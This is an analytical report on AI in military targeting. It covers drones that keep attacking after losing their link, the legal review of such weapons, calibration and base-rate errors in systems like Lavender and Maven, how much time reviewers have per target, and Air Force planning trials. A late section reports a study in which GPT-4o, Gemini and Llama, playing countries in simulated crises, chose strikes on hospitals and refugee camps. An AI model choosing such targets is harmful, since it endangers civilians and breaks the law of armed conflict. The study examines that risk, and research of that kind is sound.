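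CSIS describes "last-mile" guidance as taking over once the drone can see the target and the operator has confirmed it, so the drone tracks a target that a person chose. The analysts describe the Hornet as more autonomous, because its crew sends it towards an area and the software finds something there to attack. Russia may also have let software choose targets by May 2025. The Institute for the Study of War relays reports of a Russian drone that detects, classifies and selects targets, and does not need an operator to authorise the strike.

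Autonomous weapons are easy to tell from other weapons on paper, but a lost link makes the distinction much harder to apply in flight. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon much as the field generally does, although Ukraine has no official definition, according to CSIS.

Suppose an operator selects a military truck on a road, and the link to the drone then fails. If the camera keeps the truck in view, the software is still following the operator's choice. Now suppose the truck drives under some trees and three trucks come out the other side. If the software picks the best match, it has made part of the choice itself. If the link had failed before the operator selected anything, and the drone had gone looking for a truck on its own, the software would have made the whole choice. The same drone could do all three on different days without anyone changing its settings.

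Better tracking could make the case with the three trucks more common. Azhnyuk says his newer software recognises a target as it passes through shadows or trees, whereas simpler software locks on to a patch of pixels and loses the target. This should help the drone stay with the right vehicle, but software that recognises trucks in general can also find a different truck.

Manufacturers advertise a drone's ability to keep attacking after it loses its link to the operator. The Kyiv Post reports that TAF Drones, a Ukrainian company, said its homing function takes control when communication is lost and guides the drone to strike "Alone. Without you". A reviewer would want to know whether the operator must pick a target before this function can start.

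Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian missile and drone maker Fire Point, explains two kinds of human control in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. With a "human in the loop", a person takes part in the critical decision. With a "human on the loop", the system carries out some stages by itself while a person watches and can step in. The second kind needs a working link, which can be cut by jamming, the main reason for buying these systems. Claims that the operator can always intervene are therefore often true only while the link works.

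An association of Ukrainian arms makers told РБК-Україна that most combat systems leave the final decision to fire to a commander or operator. Even if this is true, the time between that decision and impact matters. A person who confirms a target a few seconds before a strike has seen roughly what the drone will hit. During a long flight without contact with the operator, children may get into a targeted vehicle or soldiers may surrender, and the operator can no longer carry out the legal duty to call off the attack. One expert told UNN that an error during such a flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

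### Testing and the legal review

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews new weapons under its own rules. The article does not set a review procedure or require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely see them.

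Reviewers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. For AI guidance, the answer to the last question depends on test results, which a lawyer has to get from engineers. The two of them should settle at least these points:

- What share of all launches ended in a hit on the chosen object?
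- When the weapon missed, did it land at random, or did it steer into something else? What was it?
- What does the weapon do if the link fails before the operator has chosen a target, after the choice, or after the target has gone out of view? Can the commander make it abandon the attack in each case?
- Did the tests include moving targets, and civilian vehicles that resemble military ones?
- Does the crew know when the guidance is unreliable? CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in anything from 30 minutes to a day, which may be enough to operate the function but leaves little time to learn when it fails.

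Rare errors take many tests to find. If the software locks on to the wrong object in 1% of attacks, the chance of seeing no such error in 100 independent trials is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so testers could easily miss the problem. With 300 trials, the chance falls to about 5%, so testers who saw no errors could say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below roughly 1%. But if those trials all took place in open fields, the error rate in a town could still be quite different.

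### When the software changes after the review

A single review works best for a weapon that behaves the same way for its whole service life. The behaviour of recognition software changes because engineers keep retraining it to deal with new decoys and camouflage, as CSIS describes. An updated drone looks the same, but it may recognise more types of vehicle or misidentify some that the old version identified correctly.

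If testers start again with each version, running 300 trials for an update every two weeks would add up to 7,800 trials a year. That interval is plausible, since Patt told Congress that a new weapon is at its most effective for only about two weeks before the enemy learns to counter it. An army at war therefore has strong reasons to update quickly, and it may notice a drop in the hit rate more readily than a lock on the wrong target that kills civilians.

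The ICRC's guidance on these reviews covers modified weapons as well as new ones. Yet an army that repeated the full procedure for every update would probably skip either updates or reviews. A more workable approach is for the original review to approve the weapon only for certain kinds of target and surroundings, and with a fixed response to a lost link. Testers could then run each new version through a standard set of trials, including every past case in which the software chose the wrong object, and lawyers would repeat the full review when an update went beyond the approved limits. Small changes can add up, so testers should compare each version with both the previous version and the one the lawyers approved.

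In Ukraine, companies sell guidance modules separately from drones, and CSIS reports that the military is formally adopting them so that units can fit them to many kinds of drone. A module that passed its tests on one drone may behave differently on another with a different camera or a faster airframe, so the review has to cover the module and drone together. The army also needs to record which version of the software each drone carried. Otherwise, an investigator trying to learn why a drone turned away from a truck and hit a bus may test the wrong version.

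## Checking an identification made with AI

Long before a strike, software may label a shape in a satellite image as a missile launcher or add a man's name to a list of suspected fighters. An analyst then has to decide whether the identification is right, often using a confidence score or an accuracy rate from a test. Both numbers are easy to misread, and a system that seems 90% reliable can produce a list made up mostly of civilians.

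### What a confidence score means

A recognition model usually gives each object it marks a confidence score. In an example from the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a system identifies a vehicle as an enemy battle tank with 85% confidence and recommends an artillery strike.

A score of 85% for "tank" means there is an 85% chance that the vehicle is a tank only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the share of its answers that are correct. To check this, testers collect the outputs that scored about 85%, establish what each object was, and count how many the model got right. If 850 out of 1,000 are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 600 are right, an officer who trusts the score will expect 150 mistakes and get 400. Testers have to repeat the count at other levels, because a model's scores can be accurate around 60% and far too high around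 95%.

A calibrated model can still be useless. If half the vehicles in a test are tanks, a model that scores every vehicle as 50% likely to be a tank is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish tanks from tractors. Testers therefore also need to know how well the scores separate tanks from other vehicles.

Some scores aren't probabilities. A system might add points for each suspicious characteristic and give a man 80 out of 100, although nobody has checked what share of men with that score were fighters.

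### Why a model that tested well can fail

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition model, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The model had worked well under perfect conditions. Testers first gave it data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. With the second sensor's data, the model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

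Users often guard against errors by ignoring results below a certain score. This would have helped little here, because the wrong answers had high scores too. Simpson's figures are approximate, and he did not say how many images the testers used. Military Times later wrote that the model scored 25% in "real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. I still give his account some weight because he was describing a failure in his own service.

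Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls a model "brittle" when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Developers of driverless cars can reduce this problem by filming more pedestrians and streetlights. Developers of military models have a much harder time photographing Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle, so they increasingly add artificial images generated from real ones.

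The same problem appeared in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The Americans gathered more satellite images and asked companies to retrain the models overnight, using pictures of the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The models then started to find targets. Retraining can quickly fix a model that fails in new surroundings, but somebody has to notice the problem and have new images.

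An enemy also changes its appearance on purpose. The ICRC warns that deception can quickly make training data obsolete, and that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that no test anticipates. Ihor Matviyuk runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, so he has little reason to understate what they can do. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because of camouflage. He finds it effective in large offensives, where targets are in the open.

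Camouflage mostly makes software miss real targets. Civilians are in more danger when software marks someone or something harmless as a target. The ICRC gives the example of people who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers.

Language models can also cause false identifications. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute describes an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of such models to translate intercepted Arabic. In one case, a model confused a word for "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list before someone caught the mistake. Testing how well software recognises vehicles would not have revealed this weakness.

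In October 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that AI in a simulated battle had cut the time needed to identify a target and decide on a response from up to five hours to one hour, and had also improved accuracy. The simulation could test the AI only against situations its designers had thought of.

### What the Maven figures measure

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

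"60% correct" could mean that the software found 60 out of 100 real vehicles and missed 40, or that it marked 100 objects as vehicles and was wrong about 40. Missed vehicles are mainly a problem for the army, but false marks can get civilians killed. The published figures for Maven do not separate the two kinds of error, so they can't show how dangerous its marks are.

The National Academies expect users to judge an AI system against how well the work went without it, so the comparison with human analysts is useful. But analysts normally use Maven while also looking at the images themselves. If both figures are shares of real objects found, and the software and the analysts miss objects independently, together they would miss 0.40 × 0.16, or about 6%, of the objects. They would probably miss more, because fog makes objects harder for both to see.

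In at least one known case, during an American raid in Somalia, an early Maven model detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Kraus (2026) describes the incident in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, but adds that more than half of the software's detections were wrong at that stage.

False alarms also made the early software hard to use. It examined each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off. It "was also picking up everything", Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). Analysts quickly stopped using it and returned only after the project sent someone to work alongside them.

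In August 2026, Khlaaf put the baseline accuracy of military AI at 30 to 60% and said that using it was "not really different from indiscriminate targeting". She gave no source, and her range matches the 2024 figures for Maven, so it may not be a new measurement. Those figures also don't fully support her comparison, because software missing 40% of tanks does not mean that 40% of strikes hit civilians.

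The 2024 figures could equally understate how well today's models perform, since developers have had two years to improve them. A legislator could ask the Pentagon for current figures for each type of object and weather, with missed targets and false marks listed separately.

### Why rare targets produce long lists of mistakes

How much of a target list is correct depends on both kinds of error and on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the system examines. Even good figures for both kinds of error are not enough to work it out without the base rate.

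In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 people, 30,000 are fighters. A system correctly classifies 90% of the fighters and 90% of everyone else.

| | Fighters | Others | Total | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 | 3% |
| Flagged, if the system is right about 90% of others | 27,000 | 97,000 | 124,000 | 22% |
| Flagged, if it is right about 99% of others | 27,000 | 9,700 | 36,700 | 74% |

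The system flags 124,000 people, and almost four out of five are not fighters. There are so many more civilians than fighters that a mistake about one civilian in ten swamps the correct results. The general formula is:

share of flagged people who are fighters = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate, h is the share of fighters the system flags, and f is the share of other people it flags by mistake.

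Finding more of the fighters hardly improves the list. If the system flagged all 30,000 but still wrongly flagged 10% of civilians, the share of fighters on the list would rise only from 22% to 24%. Making fewer mistakes about civilians helps much more, as the last row shows. For 90% of the list to be right, with the same 27,000 fighters on it, the system would have to classify 99.7% of civilians correctly.

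An honest developer can miss this problem. In a test with 500 fighters and 500 civilians, the same system flags 450 fighters and 50 civilians, so 90% of the people it flags are fighters. Both meanings of "90% accurate" are true in that test, but only one remains true when the system examines a whole population.

The base rate also affects how to interpret a confidence score. Suppose engineers calibrated a model on images in which half the vehicles were tanks, and it gives a vehicle a 90% score for being a tank. If the vehicle is on a road where only one in 100 is a tank, the chance that it is a tank is about 8%, even if tanks and other vehicles look the same as they did in the calibration images.

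Some American planners, however, expect to tolerate less reliable algorithms in a war over the western Pacific than in a city, Manson told Bateman. They argue that once commercial ships have had time to leave an area, almost everything still there belongs to the enemy. This reasoning holds if the area really is empty of civilians. But a fishing crew that never received a warning to leave would be in great danger, because the planners have assumed that no civilians are there.

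### Lavender and Gospel

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The system, also called Lavender, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they matched, according to Fortune (2024). People with high scores became potential targets, and the list reportedly reached 37,000 names at one point. The accounts come from unnamed intelligence officers, and Fortune could not verify them.

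Fortune wrote that Lavender was "only 90% accurate in identifying militants", which could have either meaning. The +972 passage in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) refers to errors in about 10% of cases, which sounds more like a share of the list.

The size of the list helps to decide between them. About 2.2 million people lived in Gaza, so if Lavender had wrongly flagged 10% of everyone who was not a fighter, the list would have had more than 200,000 names. Even if Lavender had covered only 500,000 civilian men, it would have wrongly flagged 50,000 of them, more than the whole reported list.

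Officers said the army approved Lavender after checking a sample of its results and finding 90% of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were listed by mistake. The sample is better evidence about the list than the system's accuracy across all civilians would be, because a system that was right about 99% of the civilians in Gaza would still have flagged about 22,000 of them, well over half of a list that size.

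The sample's value depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Fortune reports that the training data included some civil defence workers, who are civilians under the law of armed conflict. Longreads' extract says Lavender occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. If the checkers accepted such a connection as proof, the list would contain more than 3,700 civilians.

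Accuracy also depends on the cut-off score, so a rate measured at one cut-off does not hold after commanders lower the cut-off to get more targets. If the 10,000 people with the highest scores are fighters in 95% of cases, and the next 27,000 in 80%, the full list is 84% right, but someone near the bottom of it has at least a one-in-five chance of being a civilian.

Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender existed. The military said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The military therefore disputed the officers' description of the software, but the rule does not show how carefully analysts checked the targets.

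The officers said that they often spent only seconds on a name. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call this early reporting "likely incorrect". They cite a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin and write that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Their objection is a footnote in a paper about something else, so it does not settle the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, because commanders may have chosen the confidence level and some officers may then have spent only seconds on each name that met it.

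Gospel, another Israeli system, marks buildings and structures, whereas Lavender marks people, according to Common Dreams. An analyst can look at a building again the next day but still has to work out what people use it for. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, found a gap in Gospel's data after the fighting in 2021. The military had kept examples of targets but discarded intelligence on places that analysts had examined and rejected. Without that intelligence, developers would struggle to teach the software to recognize a harmless building or to measure how often it flags one.

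### How much doubt the law allows

Articles 50 and 52 of the First Additional Protocol require attackers to presume civilian status when in doubt, but neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption.

Intelligence is rarely certain, so armies could hardly ever attack if any doubt ruled out an attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it stated that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities, attackers should have as much certainty as they can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, which may be less than a criminal trial requires.

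The United States has moved closer to the Protocol. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to say that customary law contained no such presumption. Since a revision in July 2023, it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

None of these texts gives a percentage, and there are reasons not to choose one. A soldier who sees a man apparently aiming a rocket at a village may have seconds to act, and people could die if the soldier waits. An analyst looking at a suspected junior fighter asleep at home can usually seek more evidence at little risk. Some lawyers therefore favour a sliding scale, with more doubt allowed when the danger is greater. Critics can reply that commanders tend to overestimate the danger, and that a civilian should not get less protection because he resembles someone important.

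If a list has a 10% error rate and analysts know only that a man is on it, there is a 10% chance that he was listed by mistake, and they have no grounds for assuming he was not. Someone defending the list's use could say that every source of intelligence makes mistakes, and that an error rate across the list does not create doubt about any particular man on it. That is a fair argument if analysts have separate evidence about him.

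The ICRC says that technical indicators can never replace the legal judgement about whether someone is a lawful target. It also says that an attacker who relies on a single system's output is unlikely to meet the duty to assess all the available information.

The more new information a further check adds, the more it reduces the doubt about an identification. In the invented population, 22% of the 124,000 flagged people were fighters. According to Fortune, officers checking Lavender's targets mostly just confirmed that the person was a man. If all the fighters are men and half of the wrongly flagged people are women, that check raises the share of fighters from 22% to 36%. A separate source that is right about 90% of fighters and 90% of others would raise it from 22% to 71%. If the source is a phone record the software already used to calculate the score, the share may stay at 22%.

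## Deciding how much time a decision needs

Checking a name against a separate source or looking at a building again takes time. AI can give staff more time for such checks by taking over routine work, or less time by producing more targets than they can examine. The outcome depends largely on how commanders use the time they save, but also on whether there was a real deadline to begin with.

### When there is a real hurry

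Some targets can be hit only for a short time. Manson told Democracy Now! that in 2022, American analysts alerted the Ukrainians to a suspected Russian mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. An hour-long review might have given the crew time to drive away or fire at a city. If the identification was right, acting quickly may have protected civilians.

Self-defence can leave even less time. The Patriot air-defence system has had an auto-fire mode since the 1980s, and Aegis has had a similar one for as long, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026). There may be no time to consider each missile, so people have to do most of their thinking before they switch such a mode on. They can ask whether airliners or friendly aircraft might enter the area, and who will switch the system back to manual.

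Officers also make a more general argument for speed. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and military planners have long tried to complete it faster than the enemy. But a headquarters gains little by acting first on a wrong identification, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes the doctrine based on Boyd's loop as calling for decisions that are both faster and more accurate.

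Many deadlines come from the attacker's own schedule. A warehouse on a target list will usually still be there tomorrow, and the hurry to strike it may come from an aircraft's take-off time or a commander's wish to reach a daily total. It makes sense to work efficiently to meet such deadlines, but they are a poor reason to check the target less.

### Where the saved time goes

The best argument for AI here is that much of the old process required little judgement. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes army staff collecting data, matching munitions to targets and seeking permission by hand, with chances for error throughout. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who works on the Air Force's battle-management software, says AI frees people for decisions "that require moral judgement" (Breaking Defense, *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air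 Force experiment*).

In a hypothetical 60-minute process, staff spend 48 minutes moving information between systems and 12 examining the target. If software cuts the 48 minutes to 3, the process takes 15 minutes and is four times as fast, with the same time spent examining the target. Staff could double the examination to 24 minutes and still finish in less than half the original time.

The examination now takes up 80% of the process, up from 20%. If a commander asks for another large cut in time, almost all of it would have to come from the examination. People used to wait for information, but now the machine has its next suggestion ready before they finish, and they may feel pressure to keep up.

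There are signs that operators stop checking the targets that software suggests. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Manson's account of an American artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but was later clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. Manson says the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. The targeter had no obvious reason to make himself look careless, but his experience alone does not show how common the habit is.

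A heavy workload doesn't always explain a short check. An Israeli officer who used Lavender said he spent 20 seconds on each target and did "dozens of them every day", according to Vision of Humanity (2026), published by the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank. Even 60 targets at 20 seconds each would take only 20 minutes. The officer may have had other duties, but he didn't have to work that quickly just because of the number of targets. An investigator should ask how much time reviewers had and how long they spent on each target.

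### What the speed figures count

Probasco reports that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The earlier cell had a reputation as the most efficient in American military history. The comparison comes from exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. These exercises show that a small team can keep up the pace of targeting, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would approve a wrong target in a real city.

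Cutting staff also removes people who might notice a mistake. The officer who doubted the target in Belgrade in 1999 had heard about it by chance, and such a chance discovery is less likely in a cell of 20. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the Belgrade bombing and the 2015 American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as mistakes made despite large staffs and rigorous processes.

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the software, uses a different baseline for 2003, though he and Probasco may be counting different jobs. In a Bloomberg clip played on Democracy Now!, he said that 50 to 100 people had needed six months to plan for about 1,000 targets in that war, and that one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks in 2026. He meant the comparison as praise. If the person in 2026 worked 12 hours a day for all 14 days, each of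 the 2,000 targets got about five minutes.

Army leaders hoped that units using Maven could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, according to Probasco, who includes decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Vision of Humanity suggests that American forces have now reached this rate, because Admiral Cooper said that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds. But Cooper gave no number of decisions, and a headquarters may not run a process 1,000 times an hour even if each run takes seconds.

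According to GZERO Media, Manson also reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising an extract from her book in WIRED, credits the figures to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and adds that the daily total was once below 100. Hvylya describes American forces as "hitting" 5,000 targets a day, but "process" is much more plausible, since they took about ten days to strike that many in Iran.

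### How many minutes each target gets

The review time per target is the number of reviewers on duty times the minutes in the period, divided by the number of targets. If 20 reviewers are on duty day and night and there are 1,000 targets a day, each target gets 20 × 1,440 / 1,000, or about 29 minutes. The last column assumes only 20 people in total, split between two 12-hour shifts.

| Workload | 20 reviewers always on duty | 20 people in two shifts |
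|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets a day | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 targets a day | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 targets an hour | 72 seconds | 36 seconds |

These times are upper limits because they leave out meals, handovers and every other task in the cell. If two people have to review each target separately, the times halve. Targets also arrive unevenly. If 500 of a day's 1,000 targets come in within two hours, 20 reviewers have less than five minutes per target. According to GZERO Media, Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds, and a reviewer with six minutes cannot go back and check many of them.

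Good sorting could make the fastest rate less alarming. In one hour, 20 reviewers have 20 hours of working time between them. If they dismiss 900 of the 1,000 suggestions after 20 seconds each, they use 5 of those hours and have 9 minutes for each of the remaining 100. A hasty dismissal may let a real launcher escape, which can also lead to deaths, but a hasty approval can kill civilians directly, so it makes sense to require more time for approvals than for dismissals. The average time per decision would not show whether a headquarters does this.

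### The pace of the war with Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026), which used military fact sheets and statements. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that Maven helped and that the total was ten times what was possible before Maven. Manson also partly credits AI, but told Democracy Now! that the total was "not exclusively down to AI". It also depends on the number of aircraft and bombs available and on the planning beforehand.

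Later US military announcements show that the first day's pace did not last. They appear in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, Israel National News and Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. The last row uses the Pentagon's later total of 13,000 targets. The totals are rounded, so the daily rates are approximate.

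| Time since the start | Targets struck so far | Daily rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | over 1,250 | 250 |
| Just under 100 hours | nearly 2,000 | 350 |
| 10 days | over 5,000 | 510 |
| 38 days | 13,000 | 290 |

Over the 38 days, American forces struck about 340 targets a day. At that rate, 20 reviewers on duty at all times would have had 84 minutes of one reviewer's time for each target struck, but they would also have needed time to examine the targets they rejected.

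The first day's targets had also been through earlier checks. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attack followed "months and in some cases years" of planning against that set of targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Planners therefore had more time per target than the minute and a half you get by dividing 24 hours by 1,000. But an early review protects civilians only if somebody confirms shortly before the attack that the facts still hold, which apparently did not happen with the school in Minab.

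Israel National News reports that the first 2,000 or so targets took just over 2,000 munitions, or about one each, so a "target" in these totals may often be a single building or launcher inside a larger base. Staff who had studied the base carefully would not need to start again for each building, although they would still have to make sure that none was a clinic.

Totals like these can also become goals. Cooper announced the 10,000th target within hours of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post. If superiors judge a headquarters by its count, reviewers who ask for another hour lower that count and make their unit look worse.

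### Whether to strike now or wait

When a target might leave, waiting risks losing it, and a simple model shows what the choice between striking now and waiting depends on. Suppose staff are 80% certain of an identification, waiting would settle the question completely, and a genuine target has a 60% chance of still being there afterwards. Let V be the value of striking a genuine target, including any lives this saves, and H the harm of striking a wrong one.

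- Striking now is worth 0.8V − 0.2H on average.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × V, or 0.48V, because staff strike only if the target is genuine and has stayed.

Waiting is better when 0.48V is greater than 0.8V − 0.2H, which means that H must be greater than 1.6V. In other words, staff should wait if a wrongful strike is more than 1.6 times as bad as a rightful one is valuable. For any level of certainty p and any chance s that a genuine target stays, the threshold is:

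H / V = p(1 − s) / (1 − p)

The threshold depends heavily on both numbers. If the target is 90% likely to stay, the threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.4, so waiting can be better even when a mistake does less harm than a success does good. If staff are 95% certain and the target is 60% likely to stay, the threshold rises to 7.6. If waiting would reveal only half of the wrong identifications, the original threshold doubles to 3.2.

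AI can be a reason to wait longer before attacking. If software can reliably follow a vehicle through traffic, the vehicle is less likely to escape, so the staff can take more time to find out who is inside. They also get ten more minutes to check a launcher when software detects it ten minutes earlier. A headquarters that uses these improvements only to attack sooner gives up their main benefit for civilians.

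The calculation cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. Attackers must still verify a target, however high a value they place on destroying it. If waiting is feasible and would establish who the person is, the duty to take precautions favours waiting, whatever the result of the calculation. If waiting is not feasible, the rules on doubt and proportionality still apply, and the model leaves out the people near the target.

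The numbers also usually come from the people who want to strike. An officer who is sure that a commander is important can raise V until the result favors a strike. The model is more useful for choosing between lawful options, or for showing colleagues which assumption they disagree about.

### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI planning under time pressure in three trials in Las Vegas, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and Air Force programmers built tools in about two weeks, and military staff tried them in simulated battles.

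In the first trial, American and Canadian staff worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force said AI made decisions seven times as fast and that machine errors were "on par with human error". Because the staff used the AI in their second scenario, some of the improvement could have come from practice.

The second trial, in July, covered choosing a weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude said people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as many plans per minute, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, put the speed gain at sixteenfold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH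 wargame* (2025). The two officers may have timed different parts of the work, so a buyer would need to ask which part each figure covers.

They also differed in tone about errors. Ohlund called the software's error rates "commensurate with human error", and Henley's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, also puts the software's accuracy on par with people's. Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Such a plan looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know the weapon or hasn't checked the forecast, so finding the fault can take longer than writing the plan.

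One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, though Ohlund said that a single correction would have raised this above 90%. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 70% validity, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be faulty. The software ranks its suggestions, so nobody would read them all, and a tester should measure how often the top few are valid.

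The third trial produced the most impressive result. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that AI tools generated plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. However, the comparison favoured the AI tools in several ways.

In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all of its data beforehand. The 97% figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for human performance in general. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

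The simulation did not fully include weather either, and organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Weather caused the subtle error that Claude described after the second trial, so the 97% doesn't show that developers had fixed that error. The series has continued in 2026, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or error figures for the latest trial.

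The trials are good evidence that AI can quickly draft plans for people to correct. They provide much less evidence about how long it takes to verify a target, because the second trial began after that work was done. A headquarters could reasonably use these tools to choose weapons faster and spend the time saved on checking that the target has been correctly identified.

### Language models and legal limits

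Drinkall tested a different risk, that a language model will choose targets the law forbids. He ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which included strikes on five military targets, five dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

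All three models attacked civilian targets. Llama did so at least once in about 67% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about 17%. On average, Llama chose 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 0.9, and only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant. These strikes were a small share of the up to 252 actions allowed in each simulation, but a military lawyer would not accept even one bombing of a hospital.

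The strikes also became more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each type of dual-use or civilian target a casualty score based on three past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average score per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. If a planning tool behaved the same way, an officer who checked only its early suggestions carefully would give less scrutiny to the more harmful ones that came later.

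The study does not show how military systems would behave. Half of the actions the models could choose were strikes, which Drinkall says may have encouraged aggression, and the models were publicly available versions that are now old. The simulations also had no time limits, so they cannot show how time pressure affects a model or the person supervising it. Drinkall did not include human players, but he suggests comparing human and model decisions in future work. Giving both groups the same deadlines would make the results much more useful to a commander deciding how closely to supervise such a tool.

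## Estimating and weighing civilian harm before an attack

After staff conclude that a target is military, they prepare a collateral damage estimate to work out who else an attack would hurt. The commander then decides whether the expected harm would be excessive. Software can plausibly help with the estimate, which concerns facts about buildings and people. People disagree much more about whether it can help the commander decide.

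### What an estimate takes in and leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the American method in detail. The Pentagon released this version publicly but has since replaced it with a classified one. Planners combine data on a weapon's effects with what they know about the target and its surroundings. The analysis has up to five levels, and only the last one estimates casualties. If planners find nothing civilian within the area at risk at an earlier level, they rate the risk as low and stop. Investigators may therefore find that planners never estimated how many people an attack would kill.

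The method also leaves out some large risks. Planners assume that the weapon and its guidance work as designed. They don't count people whose presence they could not predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers, or the effects of ammunition or fuel exploding at the target. Commanders have to consider these risks separately. The assumption about guidance is a serious weakness wherever an enemy jams satellite signals, as Russia has done in Ukraine.

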